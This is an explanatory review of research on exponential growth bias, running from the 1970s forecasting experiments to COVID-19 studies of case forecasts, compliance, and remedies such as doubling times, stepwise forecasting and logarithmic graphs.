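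Early growth is most clearly misleading when a population's new members come from outside. *The spread of non‐native species* (Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues, 2025) describes "sink" populations, which persist only because newcomers keep arriving. Suppose ten infected travellers enter a country every day, each case causes new infections at a rate of b = 0.2 a day, and cases end at a rate of d = 0.3 a day, so every chain of infection tends to fade. The expected number of cases is about 10 after one day, 18 after two and 63 after ten, and it levels off at 100. Treating the near-doubling between the first and second days as a constant growth rate gives a forecast of more than 3,000 cases by day ten, while a straight line through the same two days gives 87.

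Two early case counts cannot show whether infections are arriving steadily from abroad or an epidemic has begun, but tracing how people caught the disease often can. If the first ten patients all caught it abroad, a straight-line forecast is sensible until someone finds a local infection. The same forecast is risky if the ten caught it from one another.

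## Laboratory measurements of the error and its causes

When an official has only two early counts, a straight-line forecast may be as sensible as any other. To study how people forecast growth that does compound, psychologists took figures from a known formula, asked people to continue them, and compared the answers with the correct ones. Most answers were far too low. In one Canadian experiment, the correct answer was $2,971 and the median answer was $20.70. It is less clear how people arrive at such answers, and some of the early research has serious problems.

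### The first experiment and its critics

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria published what Levy and Tasoff describe as the first experiment on the error. They showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before. Five more years of the same growth would take the index to 22,026, which Wagenaar and Sagaria called the normative value. Ninety per cent of their subjects gave an answer less than half that size.

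They also found a formula that described the answers well. People behaved as if they multiplied the latest figure, year after year, by

α · e^(βb)

Here b is the true exponent, which is 1 for this series. The parameter β is the share of the exponent that people take into account, and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. Someone with α and β both equal to 1 would answer correctly. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put β at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and about 0.04 for most who saw graphs. If α is 1, those values give forecasts of about 400 and 180. Both are below 613, the result of adding the latest increase, 93, five more times.

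People differed mostly in α. Raising it from 1 to 1.1 lifts the forecast of 400 to about 650. Someone who forecasts better may therefore expect big numbers in general, without having a better sense of how fast this series is growing.

Later researchers may have trusted the early experiments too much. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, finds serious flaws in a seminal study of how well laypeople extrapolate exponential growth, which researchers cite more and more. Hamann concludes that experienced, well-meaning researchers can underestimate exponential dynamics too, and warns that an error can last a long time when people cite a study without checking it.

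Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, objects that Wagenaar and his colleagues did not tell people what rule had produced the figures. Many curves pass through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and the simplest polynomial that fits all five reaches 4,353 five years later. Someone who found that curve would have matched the data perfectly and still been among the 90% who answered below half the normative value. In a 1978 experiment, Wagenaar asked people to assume that the process would go on "uninhibited", which rules out saturation but not a polynomial.

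Outside the laboratory, people have good reason to expect growth to slow, so a forecast below the exponential one is clearly a mistake only if the forecaster knows the growth rate will hold.

In his 1983 study of inflation, Keren answered Jones's objection by stating the rate. He told Canadian subjects that an item had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, that inflation had been 70% a year, and that it would stay the same. He then asked for the price 13 years later. The correct answer is 3 · 1.7^13, or $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70. Adding the latest increase of $1.24 thirteen more times gives $19.12, so the median was very close to a linear extrapolation.

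Keren also tested people in Israel, where inflation had been much higher. Their answers were also too low, but by less. Keren's reply to Jones, *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model* (1984), reports that people who had lived with high inflation had a more realistic β, though still too small. This suggests that they were more sensitive to the growth rate, not just readier to name large sums. Israelis and Canadians differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that experience with inflation made the difference.

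Several later studies found the same underestimation without relying on the 1975 data. In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years, and so grossly underestimated what they would have at retirement. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend the trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by giving a number. Participants extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but they underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy. The error is therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to extend trends.

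If researchers discarded the 1975 experiment because of Hamann's criticism, they would lose its estimates of α and β but still have good evidence for the bias.

### From simple interest to the correct curve

Levy and Tasoff measured the bias online in a representative sample of Americans. Participants answered questions about the relative value of two financial assets and earned more for accurate answers. For each participant, Levy and Tasoff then estimated their own α, which is unrelated to Wagenaar's and runs from 0 (full bias) to 1 (no bias). At a constant growth rate r, a person with a given α expects an initial amount N0 to become, after t periods,

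N0 · [(1 + αr)^t + (1 − α) · rt]

In their example, $100 at 9% interest becomes $237 after ten years. A person with an α of 0 treats this as simple interest and expects $190. With an α of 0.6, the formula gives $205.

This is not quite a weighted average of the correct curve and simple interest, because the compounding part grows at the reduced rate αr. The difference is large when growth is fast. For a threat that starts at 100 and doubles every five days, someone with an α of 0.5 expects 1,439 after 30 days, while a weighted average would give 3,550.

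About a third of the participants had an estimated α of 0. The median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1. At the median α, the formula gives an answer 13% too low for the savings account and 70% too low for the doubling threat. People may not have exactly the same α for epidemics as for savings, but the calculation shows why an error that does modest harm to a saver could be disastrous for a health ministry.

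The single parameter fits some answers that the older formula does not. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula implies that people who take only part of the exponent into account should underestimate growth even over one period, but three-quarters of Levy and Tasoff's sample got a single period exactly right. However, Levy and Tasoff gave their subjects an interest rate, while Wagenaar and Sagaria's subjects had to work out the growth from a series of numbers. Someone reading early reports of a threat usually has to estimate the rate and then compound it.

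Levy and Tasoff's formula also implies that a biased person's forecast will be lower when the growth rate is stated for a shorter period, because there is more compounding to neglect. Suppose three people with an α of 0 hear about the same threat, which starts at 100 and doubles every five days. One hears that it is growing by 14.9% a day and expects 546 after 30 days. Another hears that it is growing by 100% every five days and expects 700. The third hears that it is growing by 6,300% every 30 days and correctly expects 6,400, because the forecast covers only one period.

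The bias also affects predictions about mixtures of fast and slow growth. In an example from Levy and Tasoff, an investor has $100 growing at 12% and $1,000 growing at 1%. The total grows by $22, or 2%, in the first period, and a fully biased investor expects it to grow by $22 in every later period. But the faster-growing account becomes a larger share of the total, so the total's growth rate climbs towards 12%. After 30 periods, the two accounts hold about $4,340, compared with the $1,760 that the investor expects. An observer who tracks the total could make the same mistake with two strains of a disease or two factions in an armed movement.

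In other cases the same bias makes a threat look worse than it is. Levy and Tasoff describe an experiment by Ensthaler and colleagues on an asset that is equally likely to gain 70% or lose 60% each period. Many people would say that it gains 5% on average, which is right for a single period. But one gain followed by one loss turns 100 into 68, so after six of each only about 10 is left. Adding 5 each period would instead give 160 after those twelve periods. Ensthaler and colleagues found that people greatly overestimated the median outcome. The mean grows to about 180 only because a few very lucky runs pull it up. An official who adds up the good and bad weeks of a small, erratic threat could expect it to grow when it will more likely shrink.

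Steady decline produces the opposite mistake. If a threat shrinks by 10% a day, 35% of it is left after ten days, but someone who subtracts 10% of the original size each day expects it to be gone. Levy and Tasoff found that people underestimated the value of shrinking assets, as their formula predicts. With a threat, this mistake could lead responders to stop too early.

Levy and Tasoff's measure of the bias is also related to behavior outside the experiment. After they controlled for income, education, age and other differences, an α of 1 was associated with 55% to 90% more accumulated assets than an α of 0. This is a correlation, and people with more savings may have had more practice with compound interest. It is still some evidence that the laboratory answers were not just careless guesses.

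### Straight lines, quadratics and recent increases

The medians in Keren's experiment came close to a straight line, but people do not always extend growth linearly. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report earlier experiments in which people who forecast one year at a time multiplied by the same factor at each step. A straight line would require a smaller factor each time. For example, adding 93 a year to an index of 148 raises it by 63% in the first year and by 18% in the fifth. People seemed to understand that the growth was multiplicative, but they used too small a multiplier.

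Jones thinks people see exponential growth as a quadratic curve. Such a curve adds a larger amount each period but accelerates far more slowly than an exponential. A quadratic fitted to Keren's four prices gives $55.40 after another 13 years. That is much closer to the median answer of $20.70 than the correct $2,971 is, and Jones supposes the remaining gap arises because people fit the curve imperfectly. For this question, however, a straight line comes even closer to the median answer.

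Jones also pointed out that the Israeli answers were above the quadratic forecasts, while the Canadian ones were below. He argued that this pattern would be expected if people start from a quadratic and learn from high inflation to raise their estimates. Keren replied that the pattern depends on an arbitrary choice of benchmark, and that the exponential model would do just as well if the benchmark were slightly lower. He concluded that the existing data were not enough to decide between the two models.

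Wagenaar and Timmers had already run an experiment that gives better evidence. They asked 128 psychology students at Leiden to extrapolate the same rise from 3 to 148, presented as three, five or seven figures. If people fit the simplest polynomial that passes through every figure, seeing more figures should raise their forecasts. The typical answers in the table come from equations that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the students' responses.

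| Figures shown | Adding the latest increase | Simplest polynomial | Typical answer | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 404 | 737 | 780 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 520 | 2,625 | 440 | 8,100 |
| 7 | 580 | 4,035 | 320 | 8,100 |

The students' forecasts fell as they saw more figures. Neither a polynomial through all the points nor a straight line through the last two predicts this. The polynomial predicts the forecasts well when there are only three figures. It is a quadratic in that case, so the result does not refute Jones's claim that people see a quadratic whatever the number of points. But a person who saw the same quadratic each time would give roughly the same forecast each time, and the students did not.

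Wagenaar and Timmers suggested that people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring figures. This is a kind of anchoring, in which people start from the values in front of them and adjust too little. The final value cannot be the only anchor, because it was 148 for all the students. The last gap, however, was 128 for those who saw three figures and 72 for those who saw seven. The students may have based their answers on the latest increase and allowed too little for the number of further steps.

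Showing fewer figures did not help the students detect growth. Estimates of β were close to zero in all the groups and only α rose, so large jumps led people to expect a large number, whatever the actual growth rate. Wagenaar and Timmers had also seen forecasts worsen with extra observations in displays without numbers. They studied this problem as well in three experiments on duckweed spreading across a pond, published in 1979.

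The experiment gave students only 20 seconds for each problem, but if the result carries over to real threats, an official who reads daily counts may expect slower growth than one who reads weekly counts of the same threat. A threat that doubles every five days grows by 15% a day and 164% a week. Levy and Tasoff's formula also predicts that people will expect slower growth when they hear growth rates for shorter periods. Daily reports do, however, show a change in the trend sooner.

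People extrapolate falling numbers much better than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar give the example of an index that drops from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and will be about 3 after five more years. They gave 35 students in Utrecht a set of falling series and asked some of them for the value five years later. The best quarter answered almost correctly, and the median student had a β between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with the 0.20 that Wagenaar and Sagaria found for rising numbers in 1975. The rising series in the 1978 experiment gave an even lower β, so the difference does not depend on the comparison with the 1975 result.

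Falling series are also hard to reconcile with a simple account of the error. In the example, a straight line through the last two figures drops below zero within a year. A quadratic through the last three turns upwards and passes 14,000 by the fifth year. Jones proposes the quadratic only for series that accelerate, so his model would need another rule for falling ones.

Timmers and Wagenaar offer a simpler explanation for the difference. In the falling series, the figures shown have already covered most of the distance to the answer, which cannot be below zero, whereas in the rising series nearly all of the distance is still to come. The students may therefore have done better on the falling series because it left less room for error, rather than because they understood exponential change better.

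Students did even better when the question was about time. Timmers and Wagenaar asked another group when a falling series would reach a given level. The correct answer was always 1980, and the answers at the 25th percentile were 1980, 1982 and 1982 for the three sets of series. An official could use this by converting a rising count of attacks into the falling time between them. If attacks double in frequency every month, the average time between them halves every month, for example from 16 days to eight, four and two. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest doing the same with crime rates.

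The advantage was smaller with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, that would reach the edge of the graph at the same moment. In 67% of their choices, the students thought the falling curve would get there first. This tendency was strong for steep curves and absent for shallow ones.

Ciccione and colleagues (2022) give the quadratic some new support. They attribute the underestimation of noisy exponential trends to people sometimes misreading them as quadratic. Noise hides the small differences in curvature that distinguish the two shapes early on. Counts of a new threat are nearly always noisy, so these trends are closer to what an official sees than a perfect series of five numbers is.

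None of these accounts fits all the results. People who know the growth rate often behave as if they had added simple interest or repeated the latest increase, people who see clean numbers seem to multiply by too little, and people who see noisy graphs may perceive a quadratic curve. These may be different errors that push forecasts in the same direction. That would explain why the argument over the right formula has lasted fifty years, and it would also mean that a remedy for one kind of display may fail for another.

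### Poor arithmetic and misplaced confidence

Some of the error could be bad mental arithmetic, since 1.7^13 is hard to work out without help. To test this, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, had 76 business students at a German university answer 14 questions about household finance without a calculator, and then again with one. A student who corrected an answer by using the calculator must have known what to calculate.

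After each question, the students estimated the probability that their answer was within 10% of the correct one. The easiest questions involved a single investment, and the hardest involved savings plans with a new contribution every year.

| Type of question | Correct without calculator | Confidence | Correct with calculator | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One growing sum | 11% | 42% | 89% | 89% |
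| Difference or sum of two | 5% | 32% | 87% | 83% |
| Growth adjusted by a second rate | 8% | 34% | 78% | 80% |
| Yearly contributions | 2% | 36% | 10% | 59% |

For a single growing sum, most of the error came from arithmetic. These students had studied compound interest in their first year, and nearly all of them could apply the formula. Without a calculator, they still showed the usual bias, and their median answer to questions about future values was 54% too low.

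The calculator hardly helped with yearly contributions, because most students did not know how to set up the sum. Each contribution grows for a different length of time, and the resulting amounts have to be added together. An epidemic has the same structure if infected travellers arrive every week and each starts a growing chain of infection. Someone who can correctly calculate the growth of one outbreak might still have no idea how large the total will be.

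Levy and Tasoff found that, on questions with regular contributions, a third of the answers were smaller than the sum of the contributions before any growth. Errors like this would lower people's forecasts even if they had no exponential growth bias.

Their participants answered online, so they could use any tool they liked, and they earned more money for accurate answers. A third still had an α of 0. Access to a calculator is evidently not enough if people do not realise they need it or do not know what to enter.

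Overconfidence could explain why people do not use a calculator to judge exponential growth. Without one, Cordes and colleagues' students gave themselves, on average, a 37% chance of being within 10% of the correct answer, but they were that close 8% of the time. Their confidence rose somewhat with accuracy but was generally far too high. Cordes and colleagues had expected this, partly because a 2017 study by Levy and Tasoff had also suggested overconfidence in this kind of judgement. Berg and colleagues also report that many nonexperts overestimate their ability to judge exponential growth.

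However, the students were willing to pay for help. After each question, Cordes and colleagues asked them how much of their possible earnings they would give up to use the calculator. The students offered €8.52 on average for a benefit worth €7.04. For the questions about yearly contributions, they offered €8.65 for a benefit of only €1.62. Their offers rose by only 8 cents for every extra euro the calculator would earn them.

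The students underestimated their errors and overpaid for the remedy, both because they poorly understood where the errors came from. Cordes and colleagues think people may welcome almost any help once they notice how unsure they are. Their students may have noticed because they had to state their confidence after every question. An official reading a morning briefing usually isn't asked to do this, and may never think to request a projection.

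### Whether training protects people

Most of these experiments tested students or the general public. The results apply to officials only if training and experience do little to reduce the bias.

There is some evidence that educated and numerate people also make the error. Berg and colleagues report that even people with an advanced education in mathematics have the misconception. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between α, their measure of the bias, and either age or education. Cordes and colleagues' students averaged 3.93 out of 4 on a financial literacy test and 9.3 out of 10 on a numeracy test, but only 11% of their unaided answers to the easiest questions were close to correct.

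Keren's comparison of Canada and Israel is the main evidence that living with fast growth may improve people's intuition about it. An epidemiologist who has worked through several outbreaks might benefit in the same way. But the Israeli subjects still gave answers that were too low, even after years of soaring prices.

Professional forecasters also have advantages that the experiments deliberately removed. Timmers and Wagenaar allowed 30 seconds for each numerical problem and told people to avoid formal mathematics. An epidemiologist has a computer, several days and colleagues to check the result. Cordes and colleagues' figures suggest that such advantages could make a large difference. The same students who were right 11% of the time by intuition were right 89% of the time with a pocket calculator, as long as the growth rate was known and the problem was simple.

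Intuition may still determine whether anyone asks an epidemiologist for a forecast and how a minister reacts to it. A minister who expects a few hundred cases may suspect a mistake in a model that predicts 6,400. The experiments can show that an untrained reader is likely to react this way, but scored forecasts from real outbreaks are better evidence of how well specialists forecast.

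## COVID-19 studies of the public and tests of ways to reduce the error

Most of the laboratory experiments used invented figures about pollution, prices or savings. In March 2020, psychologists could ask people about a real threat while cases were still doubling, and what they thought should be done about it. Most people again underestimated the growth. It is harder to establish whether this made them less careful, and attempts to correct the error produced some contradictory results.

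### What people expected the virus to do

Lammers and colleagues ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of that month. In the study described earlier, participants stated the case totals for the previous five days and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives described a flatter curve than liberals did, partly because they overestimated the early totals by more. Lammers and colleagues connect this difference with President Trump's remarks playing down the virus, but they do not report asking participants where their numbers came from.

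In another of the studies, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates for the past week then curved upwards more than the other half's, though still less than the real totals did.

In the remaining study, participants knew the current count and its three-day doubling time, and forecast the count 15 days later. Half answered straight away. The others first wrote down an estimate for every third day along the way, and their final estimates were 173% higher on average, although the steps gave them no new facts about the virus. With a three-day doubling time, a count takes a little over four days to grow by that much, to about 2.7 times its size.

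People who misstate past case totals may just not have followed the news. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, avoided this problem by showing 334 participants from 43 countries three weekly case totals from an unnamed country and asking them to forecast the next two. The totals were real and came from Germany, the United States, France or Spain, but never from the participant's own country. Participants could earn extra money for forecasts within 5% of the actual total.

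The median participant missed 42% of the first week's growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. If cases had gone from 100 to 1,000, this person would have forecast about 380. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, this corresponds to using 58% of the exponent, compared with about 20% in the early experiments with numbers. The comparison is rough because the earlier subjects looked five steps ahead and their answers also reflected a general tendency to give large numbers.

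People expected the epidemic to accelerate, but by much less than it did. In the preprint of the study, Banerjee and colleagues compare the increase in the second forecast week with the increase in the first. Early in the epidemic, the real increase was 5.9 times as large in the second week, while in the median forecast it was 2.0 times as large. In a linear forecast, the two increases would have been equal.

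Living through more of the epidemic did not seem to reduce the error. The median participant missed 35% of the growth in countries that had fewer than 100 cases on 21 March, and 57% in countries with 1,000 or more. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people in the harder-hit countries may have grown tired of the subject, though their evidence is only indirect. Keren, by contrast, found that Israelis, who had lived with high inflation, forecast prices better than Canadians. Years of shopping at rising prices may teach people more about growth than a few weeks of alarming news. In the COVID-19 study, participants with a university degree did worse than those without one.

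In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers showed 266 online workers graphs of real cases in the United States, Singapore, Japan and Poland. The workers forecast the totals one, three, five and ten days ahead, and 77% of their forecasts were too low. In a companion study with an invented country whose cases followed an exact exponential formula, 72% of forecasts were too low.

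The 77% is weaker evidence of exponential growth bias than it looks, because the average forecast for the four real countries was already 31,200 cases too low one day ahead, compared with 45,635 ten days ahead. A straight line and an exponential curve nearly coincide over a single day, so much of the one-day shortfall probably had another cause, such as misreading the graph. The forecasts for the invented country are better evidence, because their average shortfall grew from 3,406 cases after one day to 12,725 after ten.

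Participants can also misunderstand the question. In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,198 people on 28 March 2020 and asked them to forecast cumulative US cases. They excluded 400 people for predicting that the total would fall, which a cumulative total can't do. Some of these people may have thought the question was about new cases. Researchers who keep such answers in their data will find more underestimation than there is.

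### Whether the error changed what people did

Lammers and colleagues also asked their participants about social distancing. Those who had read the warning supported it more than those who had not, and those who had forecast in steps supported distancing and a lockdown more than those who had forecast in a single step. If the instructions had no effect, a difference as large as either of these would occur about one time in fifty.

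The instructions were assigned at random, so they very probably caused the extra support, though they may not have done so by correcting people's forecasts. The warning told people that many others were wrong about the virus, which hints at the opinion the researchers hoped to hear. The steps contained no such hint, so their effect is better evidence that seeing the growth changes minds. Lammers and colleagues also found that the higher forecasts statistically accounted for the extra support, but they had not assigned the forecasts at random.

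Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the stepwise study in November 2020 with 124 German students. Those who received help with the forecast rated their approval of limits on social contact about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. The help had no clear effect on approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or part-time remote schooling, though the sample was too small to rule out modest effects. With four independent outcomes, there is a 19% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test by luck alone. Jäckle and Ettensperger think the pattern makes sense, because everyone can see how fewer contacts would slow a virus.

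Among people who had received no help, the link between forecasts and opinions was weak. In Ryan and Evers's study of the invented country, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that it should ban gatherings, close businesses and ask people to stay at home. Participants whose forecasts were 10,000 cases higher rated their agreement only about 0.13 points higher.

People who approve of distancing do not necessarily practise it, and their behaviour is hard to measure with surveys. *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, a study of German students, deliberately measured attitudes rather than behaviour, because people may be reluctant to admit to conduct that others would see as antisocial.

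Banerjee and colleagues found that people who underestimated growth more said they stayed at home less and were less careful to avoid gatherings and close contact. They also thought it more acceptable for others to break the rules. However, they reported wearing masks more often, perhaps because they went out more. The overall link was weak. In the preprint's regressions, the bias alone explained between 0.5% and 2% of the variation in reported compliance. On the average measure of the bias, a person who expected no growth would score only about a fifth of a standard deviation lower on compliance than someone who forecast perfectly.

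Nikolov, Pape and colleagues (2020), in *Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior*, surveyed about 900 people in seven US states between May and July 2020. They asked about days spent outside the home, non-essential trips and keeping six feet away from others. People with more exponential growth bias reported less distancing, even after controls for income, education, cognitive skill and attitudes to risk. Demographic characteristics mattered more than this bias. White, Republican and richer participants distanced less, and people who lived in densely populated areas or worried about their own health distanced more.

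Nikolov and colleagues caution against reading these links as causal. Political views, for example, could affect both growth estimates and distancing. Republicans in the Nikolov survey distanced less, and conservatives in Lammers and colleagues' study underestimated growth more. Someone who trusts politicians who call the virus harmless may expect few cases and also stop distancing, without the first causing the second. Statistical controls can remove only part of this confounding.

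Worry seems to have mattered more than numeracy to students' intentions to take precautions against COVID-19. Sobkow, Zaleskiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors*, studied 253 students in Poland. They expected numeracy, which they had tested two weeks earlier, to be related to the students' intentions, but the predictors they single out are worry, perceived risk and the feeling that the pandemic could be controlled. Students who worried about their health were readier to follow strict rules, while those who worried about their personal freedom were less ready. Showing some students a graph of cases in Poland, alone or beside other countries, had no significant effect. However, the study was too small to reliably detect effects as weak as the links that Banerjee and colleagues found.

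Banerjee and colleagues also cite a study by Pennycook and colleagues in which people who reasoned better held fewer false beliefs about COVID-19. Better reasoning did not reliably predict how risky people thought the virus was or whether they intended to change their behavior.

People can underestimate an epidemic's growth and still think they are in danger. According to *Know your epidemic, know your response*, Americans in mid-March 2020 put their own chance of infection in the next three months at 20% on average. That is high for a country with a few thousand confirmed cases, and it fits scenarios in which the virus could no longer be contained. Someone who feels this much at risk has a reason to stay at home, even if they badly misjudge next week's case total.

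The randomized experiments measured opinions, and only non-randomized surveys asked about behavior. Correcting the error therefore probably makes people somewhat more willing to support restrictions, but whether it also makes them keep farther apart is still unknown.

### Doubling times and time gained

Schonger and Sele tested whether describing growth differently helps people understand it. They surveyed 459 students in Switzerland, nearly all from fields outside science and engineering, on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the country's schools and most shops were closed. All read the scenario described earlier, in which a country with 974 cases can slow the spread. Some read that the measures would cut daily growth from 26% to 9%, and others that they would lengthen the doubling time from three days to eight, which is almost the same thing. Within each group, half the students answered questions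 about the number of cases after 30 days, and half about the number of days until the country reached one million cases.

| Growth stated as | Answer in | Spread without measures: correct | Median answer | Benefit of measures: correct | Median answer | Share who underestimated the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate | Cases | 999,253 | 15,000 | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Doubling time | Cases | 997,376 | 256,000 | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |
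| Daily growth rate | Days | 30 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 44% |
| Doubling time | Days | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 36% |

The median answer of 15,000 is too low by a factor of 67. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day would give about 8,600, so the typical student allowed for a little compounding. Describing growth in doubling times raised the median to 256,000, still only about a quarter of the correct figure.

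Doubling times probably helped partly by making the arithmetic easier. Thirty days contain exactly ten three-day doublings, and many people know or can work out that ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand, whereas compounding 26% thirty times in one's head is nearly impossible. The advantage might be smaller with a less convenient doubling time, though it also appeared with the eight-day doubling time. Students given that figure had a median answer of 15,000, close to the correct 13,105, while those given a rate of 9% had a median of 5,000.

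The students were even worse at judging the benefit of slower growth, an error called mitigation bias. Cutting daily growth from 26% to 9% lowers the growth rate by about two-thirds, but it lowers the number of cases after 30 days by 98.7%. Even among students who read doubling times, the median estimate of cases avoided was about a twelfth of the correct number.

Poor forecasts explain only part of this underestimate, since most students' estimates of the benefit were lower than their own forecasts implied. The shortfall depended on the order of the questions. In Schonger and Sele's later paper, students who estimated the benefit first put it at roughly 37% of the gap between their two forecasts when given growth rates and 14% when given doubling times. Among students who made the two forecasts first, the figures were 69% and 81%. A health ministry could copy this second order by showing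 the public forecasts with and without a measure before discussing what the measure would achieve. It would have to supply the forecasts itself, because the students' own forecasts implied too small a benefit. When they were given growth rates, their median forecast for fast growth was only 10,000 cases higher than their median forecast for slow growth.

Asking about time removed most of the bias. Among students who read doubling times, the median answer was that the measures would gain 50 days, which was correct, though 36% of this group still answered too low and others too high. Errors also look smaller in days, since a ten-day error at a three-day doubling time corresponds to a tenfold error in cases. But this cannot explain why the answers stopped falling mostly on one side, so thinking in days does seem to remove a bias.

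It is less clear that officials should always talk about time gained. Schonger and Sele do not report whether the students supported the measures, and "50 days" may persuade people less than "985,000 cases". Talking about time gained could also suggest that all the cases will happen anyway. Whether they do depends on what a country does with the extra days, such as adding hospital beds or developing a treatment.

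### Graphs, tables and logarithmic scales

Many people followed the pandemic through line graphs, which may be a poor way to show it. Banerjee and colleagues showed some participants three weekly totals as a graph and others the same totals as numbers, and those who saw numbers made significantly less biased forecasts. In three experiments with 1,565 people in all, Fansher and colleagues consistently found that tables led to more accurate forecasts than line graphs of the same data, but people who saw the graphs were more confident. Timmers and Wagenaar had found the same advantage for numbers in the 1970s.

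Tables are not better than graphs for every purpose. Fansher and colleagues describe a 1984 review in which 12 studies favored tables, seven favored graphs and ten found no difference. But few of the older studies they discuss involved exponential growth, and the newer results on it agree with one another.

The usual proposal for improving the graph itself is a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal ratios, rather than equal numbers of cases as on a linear axis, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, and someone who extends that line with a ruler correctly forecasts exponential growth.

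In April 2020, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues gave 122 volunteers a short explanation of logarithmic scales, showed them graphs of the first 20 days of invented outbreaks, and asked them to estimate the cases on day 30 (*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 2021). For the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day, estimates from logarithmic graphs were close to correct. The logarithmic scale also helped when the growth was 34% a day. For the three faster outbreaks, the clearest result was that one linear graph misled people more than the rest. Its axis ran to 10,000 cases, as it would if the graph also showed a country with a much larger epidemic, so the smaller outbreak looked almost flat.

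However, many people misread logarithmic axes. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave Lithuanian students a graph of invented daily case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. Half the students saw a linear scale and half saw a logarithmic one. The table gives the share who answered each question correctly.

| Question | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
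|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two periods did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The logarithmic scale was worse for describing what had happened but better for seeing where the trend was heading. The students who had the linear scale forecast numbers that were too low, and those who had the logarithmic scale forecast numbers that were too high.

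People may have forecast too many cases because they misread the axis. The point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis is 316, but someone who treats the axis as linear will read it as 550. Such a reader can extend the line correctly and still report too many cases. The same mistake may have offset some of the underestimation by Hutzler and colleagues' volunteers, making their forecasts look better than they were. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues think that too high a forecast is often the safer error in an epidemic. They also cite an earlier experiment in which logarithmic graphs caused overestimation with noise-free data, though real case counts are usually noisy.

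Other researchers found that logarithmic scales made forecasts worse. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed people graphs of COVID-19 deaths. Those who saw a logarithmic scale understood the past less well and predicted the future less accurately. Ryan and Evers also report larger errors with logarithmic graphs, but only after changing how they handled extreme answers. Their preregistered tests showed no significant difference in accuracy. Forecasts from logarithmic graphs were more often too high in their study of real countries and more often too low in their study of an invented country.

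The length of the forecast may explain part of the disagreement. Ryan and Evers asked for forecasts as little as one day ahead, where reading the current total correctly matters more than projecting it. Hutzler and colleagues' volunteers forecast ten days ahead for an outbreak that would grow several-fold, so misjudging the growth caused more error than misreading the axis. The volunteers had also just had the scale explained to them, unlike most newspaper readers.

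The scale also affects how alarming a graph looks. In a larger study of 891 participants, Ryan and Evers found that people who saw logarithmic graphs gave lower ratings of growth, danger and the need for action than those who saw linear graphs, and had weaker intentions to wear masks and keep their distance. These results held in the preregistered tests. Romano and colleagues likewise found that the scale changed people's worry and policy preferences. A logarithmic graph could therefore improve someone's forecast and still leave them calmer, because a straight, gently rising line looks less urgent. However, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* reports no effect on support for confinement.

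### Which remedies hold up

Knowing about the bias does not protect people from it. Among Schonger and Sele's students who gave their answers as numbers of cases, 83% of those who read growth rates and 91% of those who read doubling times thought that most other participants had guessed too low. Most of these students also guessed too low themselves. Lammers and colleagues' warning may have worked better because it included the information that cases were doubling every three days, which the comparison group did not receive.

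Hearing about exponential growth for months did not help much either. Jäckle and Ettensperger expected their German students to do well, because most had recently left school and politicians had talked about exponential growth since March. The students still underestimated it about as badly as the Americans had.

Forecasting in steps has worked in two countries. In Jäckle and Ettensperger's German study, students learned that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 three days later, and estimated the number on 9 April. Those who received help forecasting in steps gave estimates 142% higher on average than the others, close to the 173% in the American study. But the help included advice to double the number every three days, while the other students had to notice the doubling themselves, so the German result can't show how much the steps contributed.

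The American result has a different weakness. Jäckle and Ettensperger reanalysed the data and concluded that 10% to 15% of participants had probably not read the questions properly or had answered at random. Random answers raise the average, because a guess can be far too high but can't go below zero. Careless participants would not create a difference between the groups if they were equally common in both, but they make the exact figure of 173% unreliable.

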